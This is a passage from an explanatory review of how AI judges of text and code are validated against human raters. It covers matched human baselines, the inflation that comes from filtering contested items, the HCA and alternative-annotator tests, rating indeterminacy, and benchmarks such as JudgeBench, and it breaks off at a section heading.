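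Earlier studies had usually compared the judge's agreement with the pooled label, here the median, against the raters' agreement with one another. He and colleagues call the difference the raw gap:

raw gap = alpha among the raters − alpha between the judge and the pooled label.

A positive gap favours the people. But the judge has the easier target, a median instead of another individual's ratings. The matched gap uses the matched human baseline instead:

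matched gap = alpha between each held-out rater and the median of the others − alpha between the judge and the pooled label.

| Items | Judge with pooled label | Raters with one another | Held-out rater with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, explaining why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, most contested half | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
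| Java summaries, most contested, content | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Python summaries, most contested, content | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

In the first three rows, the judge beats the raters' agreement with one another. Matching the baseline removes the judge's lead on all the commit messages and on readability. On the contested half of the commit messages, the lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06 and is no longer statistically significant, so about three-quarters of it came from the easier target.

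GPT-4 trailed the human raters when it rated how well the same messages described *what* had changed. Its alpha with the pooled label was 0.41, compared with 0.57 among the raters and 0.65 for a held-out rater, and it was significantly below the matched baseline in every group.

He and colleagues also treated the judge as one more rater and compared it with individual people, without any pooling. Over all items, people agreed with one another more than the judge agreed with them on every criterion, although the difference on readability could have been due to chance. On the contested "why" messages, the judge still agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with one another, by a small but significant 0.07.

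*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a similar correction for answers to questions about culture. Five judges appeared to beat people at rating task quality when the judges were compared with the average of three raters and the people were compared with one another. When both were compared in the same way, the judges' correlation with people was 0.42 and people's correlation with one another was 0.47. On two more subjective criteria, the judges reached only 58% and 66% of the human level.

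### When the raters also select the items

Matching barely changed the last two rows of the table, and the judge still leads by 0.43 in both. One reason is that with three raters, a held-out person is compared with the median of only two others, which is hardly less noisy than a single rating. The other reason is selection, as with the MNLI votes. Suppose three raters give a summary 1, 3 and 5, so the pooled label is 3. The person who gave 1 is compared with a median of 4, and the person who gave 5 with a median of 2, so both are three points off. A judge that gives every summary a 3 would match the pooled label exactly.

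He and colleagues used two controls to measure how large a lead selecting contested items can produce. The split-panel control needs six raters, so they ran it on the commit messages. Three raters decide which messages are contested, and the other three provide both the pooled label the judge is scored against and the human baseline. GPT-4's lead on the contested "why" messages averaged only 0.03 over all 20 ways of dividing the panel.

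For the summaries, a held-out human rater acted as the judge. The two remaining raters decided which summaries were contested, provided the pooled label and set the human baseline. The held-out rater's scores went through the same calculation as an AI judge's. Since this "judge" is an ordinary member of the panel, any lead it shows comes from the method.

| Who plays the judge on contested summaries | Lead over people, Java | Lead over people, Python |
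|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, original comparison | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| A held-out person | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo, against the same two raters as that person | 0.26 | 0.30 |

When a person took the judge's place, they "beat" people by about as much as GPT-4-turbo did. In the like-for-like comparison (the last two rows), GPT-4-turbo's lead is smaller than the person's. So the original result gives no reason to think that GPT-4-turbo judged disputed summaries better than people do, and there is some sign that it judged them worse. The original comparison was also small, with 23 disputed summaries in Java and 68 in Python.

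Selection also exaggerates people's lead on the items where they agree. On the unanimous "why" messages, people had an alpha of 1.00 and GPT-4 had 0.58. When He and colleagues let the other five raters decide which messages were unanimous, the held-out person's alpha fell to 0.76. GPT-4 was still significantly behind, but a good part of its 0.42 shortfall had come from the original grouping. On how well the messages described what had changed, the held-out person's alpha fell only to 0.93. For readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest snippets fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

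This weakens Elangovan and colleagues' argument but doesn't overturn it. Using the same labels to select unanimous items and to score the people exaggerates a judge's shortfall on those items. When no items were left out for disagreement, the judges in all three software studies still scored below the matched baseline, though the gap on readability was again not significant.

### Newer models

The original judges were fairly old, so He and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They also tried CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two systems in which several AI agents rate an item and combine their views. Both ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

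| Alpha with the pooled label, all items | Original judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Java summaries, content | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

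The newer models did better than GPT-4 at judging whether a commit message described the change, but mostly did worse on everything else. No new judge, including the multi-agent systems, beat the original on more than four of the nine comparisons. Yet on the most contested Python summaries, all five new judges scored 0.27 to 0.40 for content while people scored −0.02, so they too would have seemed better than people.

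These results don't necessarily mean that newer models are worse judges. The researchers reused the original prompts word for word, and those prompts had been chosen because they worked well with the original judges. Alpha is also lower when a judge is consistently harsher than the raters, even if it puts the items in a sensible order. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 scored −0.01 on the conciseness of Java summaries, where GPT-4-turbo had scored 0.45. A panel of three people or nine students can also agree and be wrong, in which case a better judge would score lower.

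The multi-agent systems are the main counter-evidence. On readability, CodeVisionary reached 0.52 and SE-Jury 0.46, both above the held-out person's 0.40. The differences weren't significant at first, but CodeVisionary's lead became significant when the system and the person were both compared with the median of the same eight raters. Selection can't explain that lead, because the comparison includes all the snippets. CodeVisionary also matched people on the conciseness of summaries, but it was far behind them on fluency, with 0.02 against 0.52 in Java.

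### When unanimous items get the lowest score

Filtering a dataset down to its unanimous items usually raises the agreement rate, but it can lower alpha. On the "why" messages, GPT-4's alpha was 0.75 overall but 0.58 on the unanimous ones. The drop was much larger for the newer models. Opus 4.8 went from 0.60 overall to −0.03 on unanimous messages, and GPT-5.5 went from 0.60 to 0.04.

He and colleagues attribute this to skewed scores on the unanimous messages. Alpha is

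alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

If nearly every message in a group has the same score, chance alone would produce very little disagreement. That expected disagreement is the denominator in alpha, so when it is tiny, a few small differences between judge and raters are enough to push alpha to zero. Statisticians call this a restricted range. The same effect gave one set of legal marks a negative kappa despite 79% exact agreement, but here the filter creates it by discarding the items on which scores varied.

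Nearly all the chatbot replies that Elangovan and colleagues used were understandable. As a result, the judge's alpha with people on whether a reply was understandable was −0.01, despite 97% agreement. People's alpha with one another was also −0.01, although they were unanimous on all but two of the 60 replies.

But a low alpha on unanimous items can also reflect a real fault in the judge. Elangovan and colleagues had Mistral Large 2 rate news summaries for coherence from 1 to 5. Its alpha was 0.35 on the summaries where three experts agreed exactly and 0.55 on those where they agreed least. The experts tended to be most certain about the best and worst summaries, and their median score was 5 for more than 24% of the set. Mistral kept to the middle of the scale, never giving a 1 and almost never a 5. This lowers agreement most on the clear cases and only a little where the experts' own scores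 are scattered.

The agreement rate and the spread of scores in each group usually show why alpha is low. If 97% of verdicts match and almost all are the same label, the low alpha is weak evidence about the judge. A judge that never uses ratings people often agree on does have a real problem.

### Giving contested items less weight

Separate results for each group are hard to turn into a ranking of judges, so He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It measures how far a judge's ratings are from each person's ratings, rather than from a pooled label. A score of 0 means the judge does no better than a random scorer that picks each rating as often as people do. A score of 1 means the judge is as close to people as they are to one another.

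Each item gets a weight:

weight = random scorer's average distance from the raters − raters' average distance from one another,

or zero if that is negative. Then

HCA = sum of weight × (random scorer's distance − judge's distance) / sum of weight × (random scorer's distance − raters' distance).

He and colleagues give an example with three items on a five-point scale, where a random scorer picks every rating equally often.

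| Raters' scores | Distance between raters | Random scorer's distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 |

If the judge gives the top two items a 4, its average distance from the raters is 1 on the first and 0.33 on the second. HCA is then (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. The judge's rating of the third item does not affect the score.

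HCA therefore acts partly as a filter. Depending on the criterion, it gave no weight to between 4% and 34% of items, and it gave the other contested items less than an equal share. The effect was fairly mild for "why" messages, where the most contested items made up 50% of the set and received 17% of the weight. It was much stronger for the content of Java summaries, where the unanimous items made up 51% of the set and received 88% of the weight, while the most contested received none. The resulting score is close to what dropping every contested summary would produce.

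The weighting avoids two faults of an ordinary filter. The same weights apply to people and the judge, so the score doesn't compare a judge on easy items with people on all items. Nobody has to choose a cut-off either, and He and colleagues report how much weight each group received. There is also a good argument for the weighting, because when people's scores differ more than random scores would, a judge's closeness to them is weak evidence of its quality.

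HCA's human reference is less satisfactory. HCA uses the same ratings to weight an item and to measure how closely people agree on it, so items on which the raters happened to agree count heavily in people's favour. A new person from the same pool would probably score below 1, for the same reason that a held-out person's alpha on "unanimous" messages fell to 0.76. GPT-4, which has an HCA of 0.87 on the "why" messages, may therefore be closer to an ordinary rater than it appears.

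HCA is also unreliable when people barely agree. On readability, the gap between the random scorer and the human reference was small compared with the raters' disagreement, and CodeVisionary scored 1.13. He and colleagues don't interpret that score as better-than-human judgment. They recommend publishing HCA beside the results for each group and leaving contested items to human reviewers. HCA can help someone choose a judge for clear cases, but it can't predict how that judge will handle a case on which people are evenly split.

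### Deciding whether a judge can replace a rater

Other researchers keep every item at full weight and ask whether a judge could take one person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, hold out each person in turn. For each item, they check whether the judge or the held-out person agrees better with everyone else, counting a draw for both. The judge beats that person if

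judge's share of wins and draws > person's share of wins and draws − ε,

by a statistically significant margin, where ε is an allowance for how much cheaper the judge is. It passes if it beats at least half of the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt.

This test treats the judge and the person alike, but passing depends on an average over the dataset's mix of items. A judge could pass despite doing badly on contested items if it did well on clear ones, or the other way round.

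Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the idea for datasets where different people label different items. They repeatedly draw three human labels per item, replace one with the judge's, and see whether alpha falls. The judge passes if the drop is reliably smaller than an allowance of

0.1 × (1 − alpha among people).

The allowance is larger when people disagree more, so a random labeller can again pass if people agree little enough. Three raters form three pairs. Replacing one rater with random labels leaves one pair of people and two pairs with no agreement beyond chance, so alpha falls to roughly a third of its value. If people's alpha is *a*, the loss is about 2*a*/3, which is less than the allowance of 0.1 × (1 − *a*) when *a* is below about 0.13. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a random labeller began to pass only when people's alpha fell below 0.1. They advise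 using the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2.

With that caution, the test seems to work. CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, has known correct labels as well as human ones. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges using their best prompt passed in 95 of the 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset (47%).

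Whether a judge passed depended heavily on the task, and high human agreement didn't guarantee a pass. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha among people was 0.90, and replacing one person with even the best judge lowered it to 0.61, so every judge failed. On ChaosNLI, alpha among people was only 0.28, and replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.31. Most of the datasets in which people chose between AI-generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2, too low for a pass to show that the judge had picked up anything people agree on.

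## Political texts on which trained readers disagree

An AI judge may agree less with human readers on contested items without being worse at judging them. If careful readers divide over whether a speech is emotive, there may be no right answer for the judge to match, and the low agreement would then be due to the speech. On this view, a researcher who drops contested items removes only questions that have no right answer. This is the main objection to treating the removal of contested items as a source of error.

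Some of the best evidence that leaving out hard cases inflates reported agreement comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 14 published studies that had sorted political texts into categories, and drew 100 texts at random from each. The texts included United Nations speeches, party manifestos, World Bank loan conditions and American officials' advice during Cold War crises. For each study they chose one yes-or-no question, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. Thirteen language models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, and three doctoral students trained in political science answered the question for every text, using the same codebook, a set of definitions and rules for applying the label. In addition, 165 paid crowd workers labelled sets of 20 texts.

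The models were labelling human writing here rather than scoring AI output, but the problem of checking them against people is the same.

### The same texts divide people and models

Nakamura and colleagues held out one coder at a time and compared the other two coders' labels. A text counted as clear if those labels matched and ambiguous if they differed. The researchers then checked how often each model matched the held-out coder.

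| | Seven more reliable studies | Seven less reliable studies |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a coder and a model (all but the oldest model) | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Clear texts: model matches held-out coder | 89% | 81% |
| Clear texts: another coder matches held-out coder | 92% | 81% |
| Ambiguous texts: model matches held-out coder | 66% | 65% |
| Ambiguous texts: another coder matches held-out coder | 50% | 50% |
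| Two random models differ, coders unanimous | 8% | 9% |
| Two random models differ, coders split | 25% | 24% |

The coders' 92% and 81% are calculated from the published agreement between pairs of coders. The 50% is automatic, because when two coders give opposite answers, exactly one of them must match the third. The models' agreement fell on ambiguous texts, but human agreement fell further. The models also disagreed with one another about three times as often on texts that split the coders as on texts that didn't.

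On an ambiguous text, the other two coders disagree, and the held-out coder always breaks the tie because there are only two labels. The 66% is therefore the rate at which the models matched the majority of the three coders on these texts. If each split came from one coder's mistake on an easy text, the majority would be right, and the models should match it about as often as they match unanimous coders, which a rough calculation puts at 93%. Because the actual rate was 66%, such mistakes could explain only a little over a third of the splits, even if the models were guessing on every truly ambiguous text.

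The same figures show how much leaving out disputed texts would raise the models' agreement with coders. In the more reliable studies, an average model agreed with an individual coder on about 86% of all texts, and two coders agreed on 87%. Dropping the 19% of texts on which the coders split would raise the model's figure to about 93%. In the less reliable studies, the model agreed with a coder on 77% of all texts, and two coders agreed on 75%. Dropping the 37% on which the coders split would raise the model's figure to about 90%. As with the AI feedback on summaries, comparing the models' filtered figure with the coders' unfiltered one would make the models look far ahead of people, although the two were nearly level on the full set of texts.

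### Vague rules and careless readers

Coders often disagreed about a text because the codebook was unclear. In one text, a speaker told the United Nations that climate change was threatening the existence of the Maldives, and it was unclear whether this counted as treating climate change as a security threat. A later version of the codebook resolved this by requiring that the speaker also convey urgency or a need for emergency action.

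Nakamura and colleagues used the Cold War documents to test how much a clearer rule helps. The task was to decide whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics and will to fight or about military matters. Under the first codebook, the coders agreed on 64% of texts, with an alpha of 0.27. The revised codebook gave clearer definitions, example texts and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the coders rose to 0.64, and several models reached alphas of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small, older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to follow.

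Some of the human judges' improvement may have come from practice, since the same three people relabelled texts they had already seen and one of them had written the new codebook. The models had no memory of the first round, so their improvement is better evidence that the rule was at fault.

This result supports the objection, because much of the disagreement did not come from model errors. It also weakens the case for dropping contested items, because many of those texts had an answer once someone had written a proper rule. A researcher who had discarded them would have had no reason to rewrite the rule.

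A few texts will stay ambiguous under any rule, and Nakamura and colleagues propose keeping them and reporting a range. For the share of texts with some property,

lower bound = share of texts that clearly have it

upper bound = lower bound + share of texts that are ambiguous.

If 30 of 100 speeches clearly treat climate change as a security threat and another 20 are ambiguous, the share that do so is between 30% and 50%. Dropping the ambiguous speeches would give 37.5% and hide the possibility that the share is as high as 50%. To avoid reading every text, researchers can use disagreement among models to estimate which ones are ambiguous, then correct the estimate with a random sample that people have checked.

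The study's main weakness is its human panel. The three coders were the authors, who knew their own hypotheses. They had no training on these tasks and never discussed difficult cases, because discussion would have given them information that the models lacked. A trained team would probably agree more often, which could leave the models further behind. The authors also wrote the codebooks from the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested.

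In one of several checks, five specialists labelled texts from two of the studies, half of them those on which the models had agreed most and half those on which they had agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, and the three coders agreed at the same rates. Because the texts were chosen by how much the models agreed, the fall in human agreement can't result from sorting texts by the human labels. However, the check covered only 40 texts.

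Another check used the original codebooks from three further studies instead of the yes-or-no format. One codebook had three categories and another had twelve. Models again disagreed more on texts that divided the coders. On the twelve-category task, which covered political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original labels better than the three coders did, with alphas of 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the coders.

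Results from the crowd workers suggest that disagreement does not always mean a text is ambiguous. Across the 14 studies, crowd workers disagreed more on the texts that divided models or coders. But in the two studies with specialists, they agreed only 60% of the time on the texts that the specialists found clear. Anyone who had only the crowd's labels would have thought many of those texts were ambiguous. Raters may also disagree because they are inattentive or don't understand the task, and in those cases there is a right answer that a good judge should find.

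### Forcing a choice between two reasonable labels

A single reader can also find two labels reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares making such a reader pick one label (forced choice) with asking for every label the reader considers reasonable (a response set). In later work, the researchers use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a reader finds more than one label reasonable.

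Forced choice loses information that nobody can recover from the labels alone. For a yes-or-no question about toxicity,

share who pick "toxic" = share who accept only "toxic" + *f* × share who accept both labels,

where *f* is how often people who accept both labels settle on "toxic". Suppose 30% of raters pick "toxic" for a chatbot reply. Perhaps 30% think it is toxic, 70% think it isn't, and no one is in doubt. Or perhaps 10% accept only "toxic", 40% accept either label and half of those pick "toxic". In the first case, 30% of raters find "toxic" a reasonable label, and in the second, 50% do. A company that removes any reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic would keep the reply in the first case and remove it in the second.

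People and AI judges may also choose different labels when torn, which can make the worse judge look better. In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, 40 are plainly harmless, 20 are plainly toxic and 40 could reasonably get either label. When torn, people choose "harmless". Judge A sees every reply exactly as people do, but chooses "toxic" when torn. Judge B never sees ambiguity and misses half of the plainly toxic replies.

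| Kind of reply | Number | People pick | Judge A picks | Judge B picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmless | 40 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Plainly toxic | 20 | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic for 10, not toxic for 10 |
| Either label reasonable | 40 | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| Agreement with people | | | 60% | 90% |

Judge B scores 30 points higher than Judge A. But if everyone could tick both labels, Judge A would match people on all 100 replies and Judge B on 50. If the company wants to remove any reply that people could reasonably call toxic, it would need to remove 60. Judge A would find all 60, and Judge B would find 10.

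Filtering out replies on which raters disagree wouldn't help in this example, because the raters all resolve their doubts the same way and so look unanimous on the 40 ambiguous replies. If they had ticked every reasonable label, a researcher could have identified those 40 and dropped them. Judge A would then score 100% and Judge B 83%, which would at least rank the judges correctly.

It is less certain how often this matters in practice. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compares nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice measures did up to 31% worse at a later task, such as filtering content, than judges chosen using response sets. For example, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first at judging whether summaries were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best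 judge for the purpose, added 28 percentage points of error to the estimated share of fluent summaries. On a different task, both kinds of measure ranked the same judge first.

Guerdan and colleagues had response sets from the models but not from people, so they assumed a rate at which people who pick the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured in the models. For fluency, that rate ran from about 10% to 53%, depending on the model, so AI judges clearly differ in how they handle doubt. It is still unknown whether people differ from the models as much as the models differ from each other. Fixing this takes fairly little data, since collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as having full response sets.

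### Judges that can say "hard to say"

The simplest fix that Guerdan and colleagues recommend is to add an option for doubtful cases. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) included one in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, which had models and people classify the reasoning in 220 United States Supreme Court opinions, a majority opinion and a dissent from each of 110 cases. Three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about each opinion, such as whether it follows the text of a law or the purpose behind it, and could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Pairs of annotators agreed 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47.

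Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. An AI judge can evidently flag at least some disputed cases if the form includes an option for doing so. The five questions on which annotators agreed most with each other were also the five on which the models agreed most with the annotators.

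The result is a little weaker than it looks, because with three options, all three annotators can differ only if one of them chose "hard to say". The models' hesitation on those questions partly matches that annotator's hesitation, so it is weaker evidence about questions on which two confident readers take opposite sides. When GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 disagreed with an annotator, they most often chose the opposite side. For most other models, the most common mismatch was answering "hard to say" when the annotator had picked a side.

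The study also pooled labels in a way that kept contested items, by making "hard to say" the correct answer whenever the annotators weren't unanimous. A judge then gets credit for recognizing a dispute but loses credit for siding with a two-to-one majority that may have been right.

### Whose disagreement counts

Whether labelers disagree about an item depends on who they are, and so does the answer they give when they agree. In Narayanan's study of news summaries, the AI judge's ratings correlated with those of experts on every aspect of quality (0.43 to 0.61) but hardly at all with those of crowdworkers (0.03 to 0.07).

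A stronger judge wouldn't have closed the gap. Narayanan ran six versions of the same model, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowdworkers never went above 0.05. The experts couldn't predict the crowd's ratings any better than the largest judge could. The crowdworkers seem to have been responding to something else, perhaps partly the news story itself. Differences among the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. Differences among the news articles being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the crowd's variation, well above chance.

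Both panels would have passed the usual check that raters agree with one another. In the first round, the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 only in a second round, when they could see one another's earlier scores. A filter that kept only items with high expert agreement would therefore have kept quite different items before and after that round.

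Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, because this is one dataset and the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise. But a researcher who wants to rank summarising systems has good reason to prefer the experts' ratings, because the crowd's ratings barely distinguished the systems. The choice is less obvious for someone studying how ordinary readers react to news. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only this one allowed panels to be compared on individual items. Most studies of AI judges can't show whether another panel would have answered differently.

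### Where ambiguity excuses a judge

The objection is most convincing when people see the same things in two texts but care about them differently. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI judges compared pairs of responses overall and on 87 separate qualities. Nineteen judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans. Yet all 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other plan more insightful. They disagreed about which quality mattered more, so the judges in the minority weren't mistaken. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 pairs chosen because models disagreed about them. They agreed on 58% of overall choices but 93% of the separate qualities.

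Across all the pairs, judges who chose different winners still agreed on 86% of the separate comparisons. That average leaves out any comparison on which a judge's answer changed with the order of the responses, which filters out uncertain judgments. Agreement also varied widely between qualities. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on only 66% of comparisons about whether the final answer was correct, and 64% of those about factual accuracy. Evidence can settle both questions, so at least one judge in each of those disagreements was wrong. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that disagreement alone doesn't show that a question is subjective.

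At a village meeting in India, a speaker complained that a scheme had approved payments for 13 people but only two had received them. The political science coders disagreed about whether this counted as a discussion of how public funds are allocated, and a clearer rule could have included or excluded it. But whether the other 11 people had received their money is a factual question that bank records could answer, and a judge that got it wrong would be wrong even if every human reader had been unsure. Forecasts that later events confirm or refute, and hard problems with a known solution, also have right answers. People and models may find the same items difficult in these cases too, so shared difficulty alone can't show that there is no right answer.

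Shared ambiguity also doesn't explain every gap between judges and people. If it did, judges would agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, as they roughly did on the political texts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* reports two subjective criteria on which judges agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another, even though the judges agreed with one another as much as people did. One was whether the language was acceptable, where the correlation was 0.36 among judges and 0.36 among people, but 0.21 between judges and people. The other was whether an answer contained made-up claims, which sounds more like a question of fact than of taste. Ambiguity in the answers can't explain why judges agreed more with one another than with people, since it should have divided the judges as well.

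A judge can also err by appearing certain about an ambiguous item. On the texts that divided Nakamura and colleagues' coders, two randomly chosen models still gave the same label about three-quarters of the time, roughly as often as if the 13 models had split 11 to 2. The researchers also ran seven open models ten times on each text. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the divisive texts, compared with 11% of the others, so its label changes were a useful warning that a text might be ambiguous. But Qwen2.5-14B changed its label on only 6% of the divisive texts, and the two Gemma 3 models were also stable, with no reliable difference between divisive and agreed texts.

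Someone who relies on such a model would get the same "yes" ten times in a row on a text that trained readers disputed. The label may be defensible, but the user would have no reason to send the text to a person for review. Testing a judge for this fault requires disputed texts and a record of how people split on them.

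## Answers whose correctness is known but difficult to check

When a question has a known answer, a judge's mistake can't be blamed on ambiguity. But a proposed answer may still be hard to check, because finding the one wrong step in a long solution can take as much skill as solving the problem.

### How JudgeBench builds hard pairs

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from questions with an answer key or automatic tests, such as college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each question several times and marked every attempt. They dropped any question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and from the rest made 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge gets little help from differences in style.

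Most of the filters described so far remove hard items, but JudgeBench's removes easy ones, along with questions that GPT-4o never solved. A judge's score on JudgeBench will therefore usually be lower than its accuracy on everyday questions. The filter also lowers scores most for the model that wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer in 64% of the pairs built from GPT-4o's answers, but in only 45% of the pairs that Tan and colleagues built the same way from Claude's own answers.

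JudgeBench also scores strictly, counting a pair as an error if the judge's choice changes when the order of the answers is reversed. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues recorded such verdicts as ties, which the 85% agreement figure excludes. A judge that guessed separately for each order would score 25% on JudgeBench. One that guessed once per pair and kept that answer in both orders would score 50%, the figure Tan and colleagues use for guessing.

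In 2024, GPT-4o scored 51% as a judge with a plain prompt and 57% when the prompt told it to work out its own answer first.

### How far the gap has closed

Judges have closed most of that gap. Tan and colleagues later reported higher scores for models that reason at length before answering, and two Wizwand lists of published results, *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench* and *reward modeling*, show even higher ones.

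| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% |
| o1-preview | 75% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (listed January 2026) | 84% |
| OpenRS | 93% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, closed 56% of the gap between GPT-4o's score and a perfect score. OpenRS, the best system listed, has closed about 85% of it.

Much of the improvement comes from letting the judge reason first. o3-mini's score rose from 71% at its lowest effort setting to 81% at its highest. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) limited Qwen3-32B, an open model, to 64 tokens (roughly 50 words) per verdict. The model scored 61.5%, even though it was shown each pair in only one order and so couldn't lose marks for inconsistency. On the January 2026 list, a Qwen3 model of similar size scores 84% when it reasons first. Anyone who uses a recent model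 as a quick, cheap judge may still be getting close to 2024 accuracy.

An easier test can make a judge look much more accurate. Nandakishore also tested the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-8B on RewardBench, an older benchmark, where it scored 97.6%. It scored 76.4% on JudgeBench, where its error rate was about ten times as high.

The gap has reappeared on harder tests. Hard2Verify requires judges to find the faulty steps in a piece of reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 on this test, under a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, ten points behind, and found only 62.5% of the errors. *AgentJudgeBench* tests judges on 3,808 tasks in which an AI agent has to call software tools in the right order. On the hard tasks, without the correct answer to compare with, every judge levelled off between 77% and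 82%, whatever its size. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 judges of computer code, and all were unstable when it reordered the answers, renamed variables or added misleading comments.

### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models, with three experts per response. Five of the six models then acted as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had been able to answer each question.

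The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts when the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
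| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

If ties were rare, GPT-4o's kappas when judging without a reference correspond to agreement rates of about 89% on questions it could answer and 65% on questions it couldn't. Its overall agreement would therefore be about 82% on a set where it can answer 70% of the questions, and about 72% on a harder set where it can answer 30%.

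An expert's reference answer removed most of the difference. The judge's own answer could not replace it, because on questions GPT-4o had got wrong, the judge would be comparing both responses with a wrong solution. Across the five judges, on questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after experts had verified them, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references. Wrong references also occur in practice. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

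Although the experts had a reference answer and strict marking rules, they either reached no consensus or were mostly unsure on 14% of responses. Krumdick and colleagues excluded those responses, so the kappas cover only responses with a settled label.

References also work less well where several answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge a reference answer raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, from 0.65 to 0.92 on 500 pairs. Part of that gain was automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. On summaries, where the reference is one of many good versions, having it led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, although under one of two scoring methods the increase could have been due to chance.

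Being able to answer a question isn't quite the same as being able to judge answers to it. GPT-4o solved 55% of JudgeBench's questions and picked the right answer in 57% of the pairs, but the gap was wider in mathematics and coding. It judged 75% of the mathematics pairs correctly while solving only 59% of the problems. In coding the order was reversed, with 60% of pairs judged correctly and 74% of problems solved.

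A judge that can't check an answer may rely on how capable its author seems. *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that judges of mathematical reasoning tended to favour stronger models even when those models' answers were wrong.

### Judging models as able as the judge

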